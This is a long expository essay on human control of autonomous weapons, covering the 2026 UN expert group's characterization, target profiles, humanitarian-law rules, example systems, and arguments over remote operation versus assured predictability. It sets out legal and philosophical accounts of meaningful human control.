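# Human control of military robots: remote operation and assured predictability

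## Autonomous weapons and the two meanings of human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and the landmine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, is older still. Newer designs fly over an area and search for targets. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how far to let this development go.

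Almost everyone in the dispute over autonomous weapons says people must stay in control of the use of force, but they mean different things by control. Some mean that a person, usually far away, looks through the weapon's sensors and decides on each attack. Others would let the weapon act alone, as long as the people who deploy it can predict closely enough what it will do.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

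The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on what it does by itself, and hardly at all on how sophisticated it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, bases its definition on two "critical functions": selecting targets and attacking them. In the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), selecting covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, while attacking means any use of force against the target. A weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous even if its software consists of a few fixed rules. This excludes a drone that navigates by itself, as long as a person picks the target. A 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 154 weapons with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 fitted the ICRC's definition,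 and another 50 recognized targets automatically but left people to decide whether to attack.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this kind of definition as the predominant one and finds a version of it at the US Department of Defense. United Nations experts have now produced their own. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted a report by consensus. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to it. Paragraph 25, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari reproduces in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), characterizes a "lethal autonomous weapon system". The characterization covers one or more weapons and technological components "operating together", if the combination is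 "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The scope of paragraph 25 depends heavily on the word "capable". According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said shortly before the adoption that the word applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter; the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. On that reading, a gun built to destroy missiles would seem to fall under paragraph 25 if it could also pick out and shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself.

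Delegations disagreed about the reference to loss of life. South Korea wanted lethal force in the main clause because the group's mandate refers to lethal weapons. Panama had opposed any such narrowing earlier in the same meeting, arguing that "lethal" has no basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. Both statements appear in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The adopted wording includes the loss of life, but the chair added that a system capable of causing it falls within the characterization whenever anyone uses it. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had more explicitly kept a system within the characterization even when its users only damage objects or injure people.

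Sari has doubts about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The chair held that the new phrase means the same. Sari is less sure because, in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts that find and strike a target can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is "the weapon".

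Sub-paragraph (a) also addresses how much a person may decide in advance before a weapon stops being autonomous. Its first sentence keeps a weapon within the characterization if people have only specified a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Its second sentence excludes weapons that people send against a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained this as a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a class of object and the system determines which members of it to attack, the system remains within the characterization.

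Ireland, supporting Brazil, called the second sentence a loophole. The operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer and further a weapon travels. A United States statement to the experts, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), raises another difficulty with the example of a missile that can recognize and attack tanks. The American delegation asked whether the concern is the type of weapon or the way people use it. A companion statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), lists as a separate case the operator who has no specific target in mind when activating the weapon. The missile has the same capability whether its crew fires it at tanks they have seen or at a road where tanks may appear. A test of capability would therefore treat the two launches alike, but sub-paragraph (a) apparently does not. The chair's advice to read the sentences together does not fully resolve these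 difficulties.

### Target profiles and the loop

A weapon that finds its own targets needs a description of them that its sensors can match, called a target profile. Article 36, a campaign group that works on weapons law, defines the profile in *Target profiles* (2020) as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A profile may consist of a radar signal, the shape and heat of a tank, or a certain weight on a plate. It is always a stand-in for a lawful target, because sensors measure physical properties such as heat, shape, speed or sound and cannot measure whether something is one.

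People do much of the targeting before launch. They choose the criteria, build the target profile and set how closely an object must match it, according to Sari in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). But they cannot know in advance which object will match. In Sari's example, a person can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes this as a human decision to attack that sensors and algorithms carry out, without a person specifying the time and place.

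Military writers and diplomats often describe the human role by its position in a "loop", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. Some countries have developed or bought border sentry guns that automatically pick out people but need a person's authorization to fire. With a human on the loop, the weapon goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The ICRC notes that such a supervisor needs to understand the situation and have enough time and a working means, such as a radio link, to intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack.

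These terms describe a person's role at the time of the attack. They don't cover what anyone knew or arranged beforehand. Two weapons can therefore both have the human out of the loop, even if the users of one know very well what it will do and the users of the other are guessing.

### Three rules of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on states and people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses each of the three rules that matter most here.

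Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a requisitioned civilian vehicle is one only while it carries troops. Attackers must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless.

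Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This depends on the target's surroundings, so destroying a radar could be proportionate in empty desert but disproportionate if the same model stood beside a clinic.

Under the rule of precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible care in choosing weapons and methods. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack they expect to endanger civilians least.

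### A decision at each attack, or assurance before launch

Under remote control, a person at a distance receives the weapon's sensor data and decides on each attack, perhaps under a commander's orders. Each decision covers one particular target at a known time and place. The machine may still do a great deal, such as holding its course or keeping the camera steady, but only a person may decide to attack a target it detects.

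Assured predictability means justified confidence about what a weapon will do and cause in the conditions where people use it. This is separate from how often the weapon breaks down. The commander makes the decision before launch, and depends heavily on the engineers who built the weapon and the people who tested it. The commander controls the whole range of attacks that the weapon might make, mainly through limits. In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS listed limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. A commander has fewer outcomes to think through with a weapon that can strike only warships, for one hour, in a closed stretch of sea than with one that attacks trucks around a town for a day.

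Delegates at the GGE's last session drew on both ideas. Bangladesh argued that control should extend beyond defining a category of targets to "determining the specific targets against which force may be applied". That is close to remote control, though a person could also determine a specific target before launch. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye read the report's references to control as allowing phases in which no person directly operates the weapon. A single text can accommodate both ideas. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft that went into the session required human judgement and control, and in another paragraph it prohibited any use of these weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires.

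The timing of the human decision has legal consequences. With remote control, the operator can apply the three rules to a target in view, but the user of an autonomous weapon must decide before there is a particular target. The ICRC concludes that users must assess every possible strike at the time of activation, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and must allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. It considers this feasible only under strict limits.

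Sari replies in the Lieber Institute article that nobody can complete the assessment so early. The duty to verify applies to the specific object, so there is nothing to verify until the weapon has found one. Some of the checking must therefore happen after launch, and if no operator is there to do it, the machine must do it or break off the attack. The two positions overlap, since both require the weapon's later behaviour to be foreseeable. But Sari's argument shows that assurance before launch must cover how well the weapon checks its targets, as well as where it goes and when it stops.

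### Five weapons as test cases

The simplest case of remote control is a piloted drone that fires only when an operator decides to. The aircraft sends video and other sensor data by radio or satellite to a crew on the ground. The crew search the images, choose a target and release the weapon, which flies to the chosen point or object. The weapon may take time to arrive, but this delay does not affect the ICRC's classification, because the user has already chosen the target, the time and the place.

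A ship's automatic gun defends against missiles that may arrive too fast for a person to target individually. Its radar detects an approaching object, and a computer tracks it, classifies it as a threat or not, and fires if it is one. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report of an expert meeting, describes a similar land system. The commander decides when to switch it on, watches it while it runs and can switch it off at any time. The computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which it will engage. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. When someone at the meeting asked whether the system's speed left a person time to intervene, a speaker answered that it operated only for limited periods.

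The third weapon is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target. The Israeli-made Harpy attacks radars. Its crew can launch it towards a designated area without knowing where any radar is, or whether one is there. The Harpy compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives at the source of a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts the attack. Before launch, people class active hostile radars as military objectives, assemble the library and set the confidence required for a match, but the weapon selects the individual radar.

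Some drones begin an attack under remote control and can finish it alone if jamming cuts the radio link. The operator flies the drone using the picture from its camera and marks an object on the screen, such as a vehicle. Onboard software stores the object's appearance and tracks it from frame to frame. If the link fails, the drone keeps steering towards the object, corrects for its movement and strikes it. The operator can then no longer see the camera's picture or call off the attack. Under the ICRC's definition, "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and the GGE's exception for specific targets suggests the same conclusion. The conclusion would change if the software lost the vehicle and searched for another like it, because the drone would then be selecting a target.

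A basic landmine has no computer, and its only sensor is a pressure plate. Once someone has buried and armed it, it explodes when enough weight presses on the plate. That weight is its target profile, so either a soldier or a farmer can set it off. An anti-vehicle mine needs more pressure. A mine may stay live for years, with nobody watching it and no way to call it back. The ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It points out that the CCW's amended protocol on mines applies several of the rules that usually govern attacks at the moment someone lays the mine.

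## Why human control became the main test

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". But guidance issued by the Ministry of Defence in 2011 had described an unmanned aircraft that fires on the basis of its own sensors, without asking anyone, and called this "entirely legal" as long as the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, compared the two statements and questioned what the minister's promise meant. The group argued that setting a weapon's parameters is not enough to count as human control, because someone always sets some parameters. It wanted the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

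The phrase came with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects, including long-term effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. In June 2013 another minister repeated Lord Astor's promise in the House of Commons. According to the record in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the minister added that a few defensive systems could run automatically, but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters". The government was presenting this as human control, although Article 36 had called it insufficient.

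That November the group presented the phrase to CCW diplomats. Its memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (Article 36, 2013), begins with two extremes. No state was likely to defend a weapon that moves around freely and kills people without reporting back. But a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not control a weapon either. Weapons such as the sensor-fused munition fall between the two. A commander chooses the area it will search, and it strikes the first object whose readings match its target profile, for example the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might also match. According to Article 36, the commander's control over this munition came from the choice of profile, the small area and the short time. So the group that coined the phrase allowed for control by prediction from the start,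 although the phrase sounds like a demand for an operator.

### Why governments that opposed a ban could use the phrase

Campaigners adopted the phrase quickly. Human Rights Watch (2013) used it at the same CCW meeting while calling for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. Many more governments supported the phrase than the ban. According to the civil-society newsletter CCW Report (2017), 19 countries had endorsed a ban by November 2017, while dozens had affirmed the importance of "meaningful or appropriate or adequate" human control.

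In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give three reasons for this difference. Anyone can understand the idea of human control without technical knowledge. Its "constructive ambiguity" lets governments with different positions share it. It also allowed delegates to stop arguing about what autonomy is and discuss how much control a weapon needs. The British ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's higher intent, which no weapon could do, so on its definition the problem lay in the distant future. The American definition, which was close to the ICRC's, included existing missile defences to which nobody objected.

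*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observed that "meaningful human control" could mean either that an operator decides on every attack or that the weapon is designed to be reliable and predictable. UNIDIR also noticed that speakers had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether they wanted control over weapons, over their critical functions or over each attack.

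The phrase also gave Article 36 another way to seek a prohibition. Its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) called for a treaty that creates a duty of control and, "by doing so", prohibits weapons that operate without it. A government that accepted the phrase could therefore find later that it had accepted a ban on any weapon that fails the test. When critics complained that "meaningful" was vague, the group answered that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open.

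The debate over military robots has produced four main arguments for human control, and they lead to different requirements for what that control must include.

### The law addresses people

No rule of IHL expressly requires human control. Article 36 (2016) derives the requirement from the structure of the existing rules:

1. The law binds people. A machine that strikes certain heat patterns is carrying out a process and does not apply a rule.
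2. The rules require judgements from "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including whether the target is a military objective and whether to call the attack off.
3. Those judgements concern a particular attack on a particular objective, in the circumstances of the time.
4. A person must therefore make them for each attack, and needs enough control over the weapon to act on them.

The duty to judge an attack would remain with a person however capable the weapon was, even if it classified every object correctly.

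Much depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack can include several strikes on several objects. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper for diplomats, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes place the attack at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law requires a judgement. In their view, an order for a whole campaign cannot serve as the judgement for each attack within it. But the law sets no maximum area or duration for an attack. An army that described a week of strikes across a province as one attack would need only one judgement, and Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will encourage such descriptions. In the ICRC's view, by contrast, an attack takes place each time the weapon selects and engages a person or object, and each attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so one launch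 may start a dozen attacks.

Governments that oppose new law reply that the existing rules are sufficient, as the British Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told parliament in March 2013. The best version of this objection accepts the first three steps. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is a person, plans the attack and judges it in the circumstances known at the time. Those steps don't require the judgement to wait until the weapon has found its target. Article 36 partly concedes this when it says that the law does not straightforwardly imply a very narrow constraint. It replies that the judgement still needs content. As the weapon operates over a larger area and for longer, the commander knows less about which civilians will be there, until the judgement is little more than approval of a category of target. National reviews of new weapons can't be relied on to prevent this,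 because the reviewers apply the same loosely defined terms.

The objection seems right, because the structure of the law does not show that every strike needs an operator. But the law does rule out a launch whose consequences nobody can assess, which the ICRC compares to "blind firing". Either remote operation or assured predictability could therefore satisfy the legal argument, provided that the prediction also covers the weapon's own checks, as Sari's argument requires.

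### Blame needs control

The second argument began outside the military debate, with *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a paper about learning machines in general. People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted, even in principle, so Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be blamed. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

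*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied a similar idea to war. If an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, the blame might fall on its designers, the officer who ordered its use or the machine itself. But the designers are less responsible for the weapon's choices the more autonomous it is, and a machine can't be punished. Sparrow also objects to blaming officers, who would sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Since nobody can be for deaths caused by the weapon, Sparrow concludes that deploying it would be unethical.

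Several philosophers have tried to close the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people and can do so for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept a "blank check" for whatever the weapon does. This would give the public someone to blame. It is less clear that the blame would be fair, because a general who volunteers for it gains no control over the weapon. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, goes further and argues that the responsibility argument against these weapons is flawed and that they are not morally problematic in principle.

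Susanne Burri's objection is simpler and probably the hardest to answer. She argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where they know the conditions for permissible killing hold. A commander who uses it anywhere else is to blame for the result, so there is no gap in responsibility.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this assumes a commander can tell these situations apart. In a crowded battle, with several machines reacting to one another, even a careful officer may not have a full picture. If the weapon then makes a bizarre error of perception, the officer can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it. The programmers, manufacturers and reviewers can each say that their part was small, or that no one can test a weapon against every battlefield. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so a court might convict nobody even though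 the act amounts to a war crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the proposal that the state should simply pay for the damage, because they do not think compensation for a loss can replace criminal punishment, through which a court declares that someone did wrong.

Burri and these critics agree that blaming a commander is fair when the commander could tell what the weapon would do, but they disagree about how often that is possible. The responsibility argument is therefore mainly an argument for predictable effects. It is strongest against weapons that learn or that operate in confusing places, and much weaker against a simple weapon in an empty stretch of sea. Having a person decide on each attack may also secure responsibility, but only if that person understands the situation. Operators can treat a computer as the real authority and shift the moral burden onto it, which the ICRC's *Ethics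 and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report on a meeting of experts, calls a "moral buffer".

### A person must decide that a person dies

Many people would object to letting an autonomous weapon kill anyone, even if it attacked only lawful targets, never malfunctioned and had a commander who accepted full responsibility for it. They argue that killing someone, even an enemy soldier in war, is morally permissible only if a person decides on that death and could decide otherwise. When a match with a target profile triggers the strike, nobody has made a decision about that particular soldier. On this view, the killing wrongs the soldier even when the law allows it.

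Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the CCW experts in 2016 that such weapons reduce people to objects: "They become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Robert Sparrow, who had earlier argued against these weapons on grounds of responsibility, holds that the duty to acknowledge an enemy as a person continues in war, and finds the absence of any human intention behind the killing "profoundly disrespectful". The ICRC report adds that a soldier with an enemy in view may hold fire for reasons that no law requires, while the weapon attacks whenever the target profile fits. Afterwards, one can say that the victim died because they matched the profile, but perhaps not why this person had to die then and there.

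Opinion surveys suggest that many people share the intuition, though for mixed reasons. In a 2015 Open Roboethics Initiative survey of 1,000 people from 49 countries, 71% preferred their own military to use remote-controlled weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remote-controlled weapons. A 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries found 56% opposed to autonomous weapons and 24% in favour, with opposition ranging from 31% in India to 69% in Russia. Some of this is distrust of the technology. A smaller 2017 survey, of the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff, came closer to isolating concern about dignity by comparing autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that caused the same consequences. A lack of respect for human dignity was still among the main objections, although the ministry's staff rated the two kinds of weapon as equally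 fair.

Burri denies that there is any disrespect, arguing that a robot following its algorithms is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this view reduces taking a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The comparison also overlooks that a robot, unlike a lion, is sent by people.

But UNIDIR raises a stronger objection to the dignity argument. If a commander intends to kill enemy fighters in a certain valley and the weapon does exactly that, the deaths do express a human intention, and it is unclear why it should matter whether a person or a machine picks the moment. The ICRC replies that an intention to attack whatever fits a description is too general. It says there must be a direct connection between people's reasons and the consequences of the specific attack, and that building, deploying and activating the weapon is not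 enough. How direct the connection must be is a matter of judgement, and the ICRC admits that the question remains open. It does not conclude that dignity rules out all autonomy.

Predictability cannot fully satisfy the argument from agency and dignity. As the ICRC notes, a weapon could attack combatants very predictably and reliably and still offend against both. If the argument is sound, a person must decide on each attack after some thought, because pressing a button by reflex would be no more respectful than leaving the decision to the machine. Its scope is narrow, however. It hardly applies to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and it is less clear whether it applies to tanks and aircraft, which have people inside.

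### Escalation and spread

One security argument is that weapons that attack without a person's decision may begin or widen a fight that no government wanted. ICRC (2021) warned of "dangers of conflict escalation", and the ICRC's legal paper adds the risks of hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with the enemy's systems. According to the advocacy paper ICRC (2026), artificial intelligence, particularly the non-deterministic kind, increases the unpredictability "exponentially". The nearest documented parallel is the flash crash in finance, where automated trading systems have produced sudden falls in prices that the traders overseeing them could not predict and that happened too fast for anyone to prevent. Two opposing groups of autonomous weapons might react to each other in a similar way.

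The other branch concerns who will own the weapons. The ICRC told the GGE in August 2026 that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse weapons that target people, and that police forces, criminals and terrorists may use them too. Others worry that such weapons make wars easier to start by putting fewer soldiers at risk.

Remote-controlled drones also keep soldiers out of danger and also spread, which weakens the second branch as an argument for human control in particular. There is a military objection to the first branch. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, point to the automatic modes that many countries use to keep ships and bases from being overwhelmed by many simultaneous threats. Requiring an operator to approve each shot could leave a crew defenceless, and a successful strike on a warship could itself escalate a crisis.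 Amoroso and Tamburrini accept supervision instead of individual approval for such defences. But they warn that as attacking weapons become faster, supervisors will have no time to question the decisions they watch, leaving "only the illusion of meaningful human control".

The argument about escalation and proliferation is the least developed of the four. Its account of escalation is plausible but rests heavily on analogy. If that account is right, predictable behaviour and limits on what the weapon may attack would reduce the danger. Having a person decide on each attack would also reduce it, by slowing things down. Neither form of control does much about proliferation, because an armed group that acquires the weapon can ignore rules about how to use it. Concern about proliferation therefore supports limits on making and selling weapons.

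### Judging the weapon by its results

Some participants in the debate think the focus on human control is misplaced. In their view, whether a weapon hits a school matters more to civilians than who controls it, and an exhausted soldier who has just lost a friend may be a greater risk than a machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed this position early on, pointing to human soldiers' poor record of obeying the law of war and suggesting that machines might do better. Engineers could program them to fire more cautiously, they might strike more precisely, and they would feel no fear, anger or frustration. Arkin presented this as a research goal and acknowledged "daunting problems", including the need to develop software that could tell targets apart well enough.

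UNIDIR describes a criterion of this kind as "predictability of compliance" with international humanitarian law. One advantage is that states have already accepted the rules, so they would need no new standard. Another is that engineers can, at least in theory, test a weapon before deployment and compare its score with that of human soldiers.

It is difficult to compare a weapon's compliance with the law to a soldier's. Test conditions may differ from those where the weapon is used, and other armies may copy or modify it and get worse results. Someone must also decide what error rate is acceptable. Soldiers are expected to comply with the law every time and can be punished if they do not, but there is no obvious equivalent for a weapon with a known rate of unlawful strikes. Engineers also need measurable stand-ins for legal concepts. For example, UNIDIR asks whether anyone would accept an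 algorithm that classified every male between 15 and 45 as a combatant.

Amoroso and Tamburrini add that performing better on average does not mean performing better in every situation. Machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition systems got them to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that any human operator would catch. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, but the argument requires only that a person would notice some of the errors machines still make. If so, a good machine with a competent person may do better than either alone, and the duty to take all feasible precautions would favour the combination. The argument fails where the person has no time to notice errors, as with the ship's gun.

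Defenders of control also argue that results depend on how a weapon is used. Even a precise weapon kills the wrong people if the information about the target is false. The ICRC makes this point about armed drones in its 2018 report and calls the claim that autonomy reduces the risk to civilians "contentious in the absence of supporting evidence".

Performance and predictability are easy to confuse because both involve testing, but a weapon could have one without the other. It might cause fewer civilian deaths than soldiers do over a whole war, while the deaths it did cause followed no pattern that a commander could foresee. Such a weapon would meet Arkin's criterion. The legal and responsibility arguments would still count against it, because no commander could judge a particular attack beforehand or fairly take the blame afterwards. The dignity argument would count against it even if its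 errors were foreseeable. But good evidence that it saved many lives would put the defenders of control in a difficult position. They would have to say how many extra civilian deaths they would accept to keep the decision with a human, and the arguments from dignity and responsibility don't settle that question.

### Drawing the line at the target

The other rival criterion is what the weapon may attack. The ICRC proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. In its 2018 report, the ICRC called the type of target perhaps the most important factor in the ethical assessment.

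The legal reasoning depends on how likely a target's status is to change between activation and strike. A warship will still be a warship in an hour, but a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or losing consciousness. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since states such as Belgium and France regard it as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy does not, even though the two thefts look the same. The ICRC adds that if armies used large numbers of weapons that could not recognize surrender, they might breach the ban on fighting so that there are no survivors.

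The ICRC considers a general requirement of control insufficient. The draft before the GGE in August 2026 required human judgement and control but contained neither the prohibition nor the restriction, and the ICRC told delegates that these omissions "significantly undermine" its effectiveness. Even a commander who knows a weapon thoroughly and confines it to a small area for a short time has no target profile that separates a fighter from someone who has stopped fighting. A rule about targets also has precedents. The 1997 landmine treaty prohibits mines that a person's presence sets off but not anti-vehicle mines, and states banned blinding lasers before they were widely used.

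Those who put control first doubt that a restriction on types of target would hold. UNIDIR observes that armies have always found new uses for weapons designed for something else, and that weapons used against equipment can severely affect people in towns. Destroying a tank also kills the people inside. Even a strike on a lawful type of target can be unlawful. The newer version of the Harpy can search for radars for up to nine hours. A radar is a military object by nature, so the ICRC's restriction would permit the attack. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that during those hours the enemy may move a mobile radar from open country to a place beside a school or hospital, where striking it might be disproportionate even though the radar is still a lawful target.

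A limit on targets deals with distinction far better than with proportionality. The ICRC's proposed treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of use, confine it to places without civilians, and require human supervisors who can intervene in time, so the ICRC does not treat a limit on targets as a substitute for control.

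## What it takes for a person to be in control of a weapon

An operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, as in Article 36's example, can cause or prevent a shot without being in control of the weapon. The most developed account of what else control involves comes from the philosophy of free will.

### Guidance control

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. People have guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it (the "mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation) is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

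A mechanism is responsive in this sense if it would lead the person to recognize good reasons for acting differently in many circumstances, and to act on them in at least some. The standard for acting is lower than the standard for recognizing, which makes it possible to blame people who see what they ought to do and don't do it. By contrast, an agoraphobic who watches someone in the street needing rescue recognizes the reason to help, but the phobia prevents any response to it.

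A mechanism becomes a person's own when that person takes responsibility for it. According to *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006), this happens gradually during moral education, as people come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Brainwashed people do not meet this condition because, even if their behaviour responds to reasons, the reasons are someone else's. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, however, remains responsible for the result.

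Fischer contrasts guidance control with regulative control, the power to do otherwise. Suppose a hidden device would force a soldier to fire if he showed any hesitation. He fires for his own reasons, without hesitating, so the device never operates. He could not have avoided firing, but he guided the action, and on Fischer's view he is responsible for it. If that is right, an abort button is not enough for control of a weapon, because it supplies only the power to do otherwise.

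### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control to machines by treating the operators, interfaces, software and weapon together as the mechanism that leads to an attack. The theory suits this purpose because it does not base responsibility on a special human power to escape ordinary causation. People can therefore remain responsible for a decision they delegate to a machine.

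Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. The whole system, people included, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define "respond" with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what would happen if things were different. Take a system that checks whether children are near a target:

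- If children were there, the system would register them.
- If no children were there, the system would not register any.
- If the presence of children gave people a reason to call off the attack, the system would call it off.

A system's good record is not enough to show that a person is in control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

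People can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Similarly, a weapon that cannot recognize civilians might satisfy the condition in a place without civilians, for as long as none arrive.

The tracing condition, which is based on ownership, requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be able to control events at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Likewise, a pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft's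 automatic systems will allow the pilot to act when necessary, and designers should make such checks possible.

Tracing can fail even when engineers know a weapon's limits well and nobody means to misuse it. The programmers may know how often the weapon makes mistakes but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders may accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, think the weapon works better than it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this creates a responsibility gap, because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

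This leads them to a middle position on autonomous weapons. They reject the view that a person must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but also the suggestion that commanders keep control simply by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. An official procedure can assign questions to a general without ensuring that the general can answer them. Before using an autonomous weapon, the general would have to consider, among other things, whether it can comply with the law in the particular place where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off immediately.

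### From the user's intent to a specific attack

The ICRC sets a narrower test of control, requiring a "sufficiently direct and close" connection between the intent of the weapon's user and a specific attack. A designer's or lawmaker's reasons, which can count towards tracking, do not meet this test. The ICRC regards predictability and reliability as ways of making the connection. It adds that every autonomous weapon puts the connection in question, because the user is to some degree uncertain when, where or why the weapon will strike.

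A match between intent and result can also be luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. Both want to hit the bullseye. If the novice hits it by luck, the result matches the intent, but the novice did not control the shot. Control therefore requires that the match result from the user's competence. Devitt also imagines an arrow that corrects its own course. In Devitt's view, no person controls its flight, yet it follows human intent better than an ordinary arrow does.

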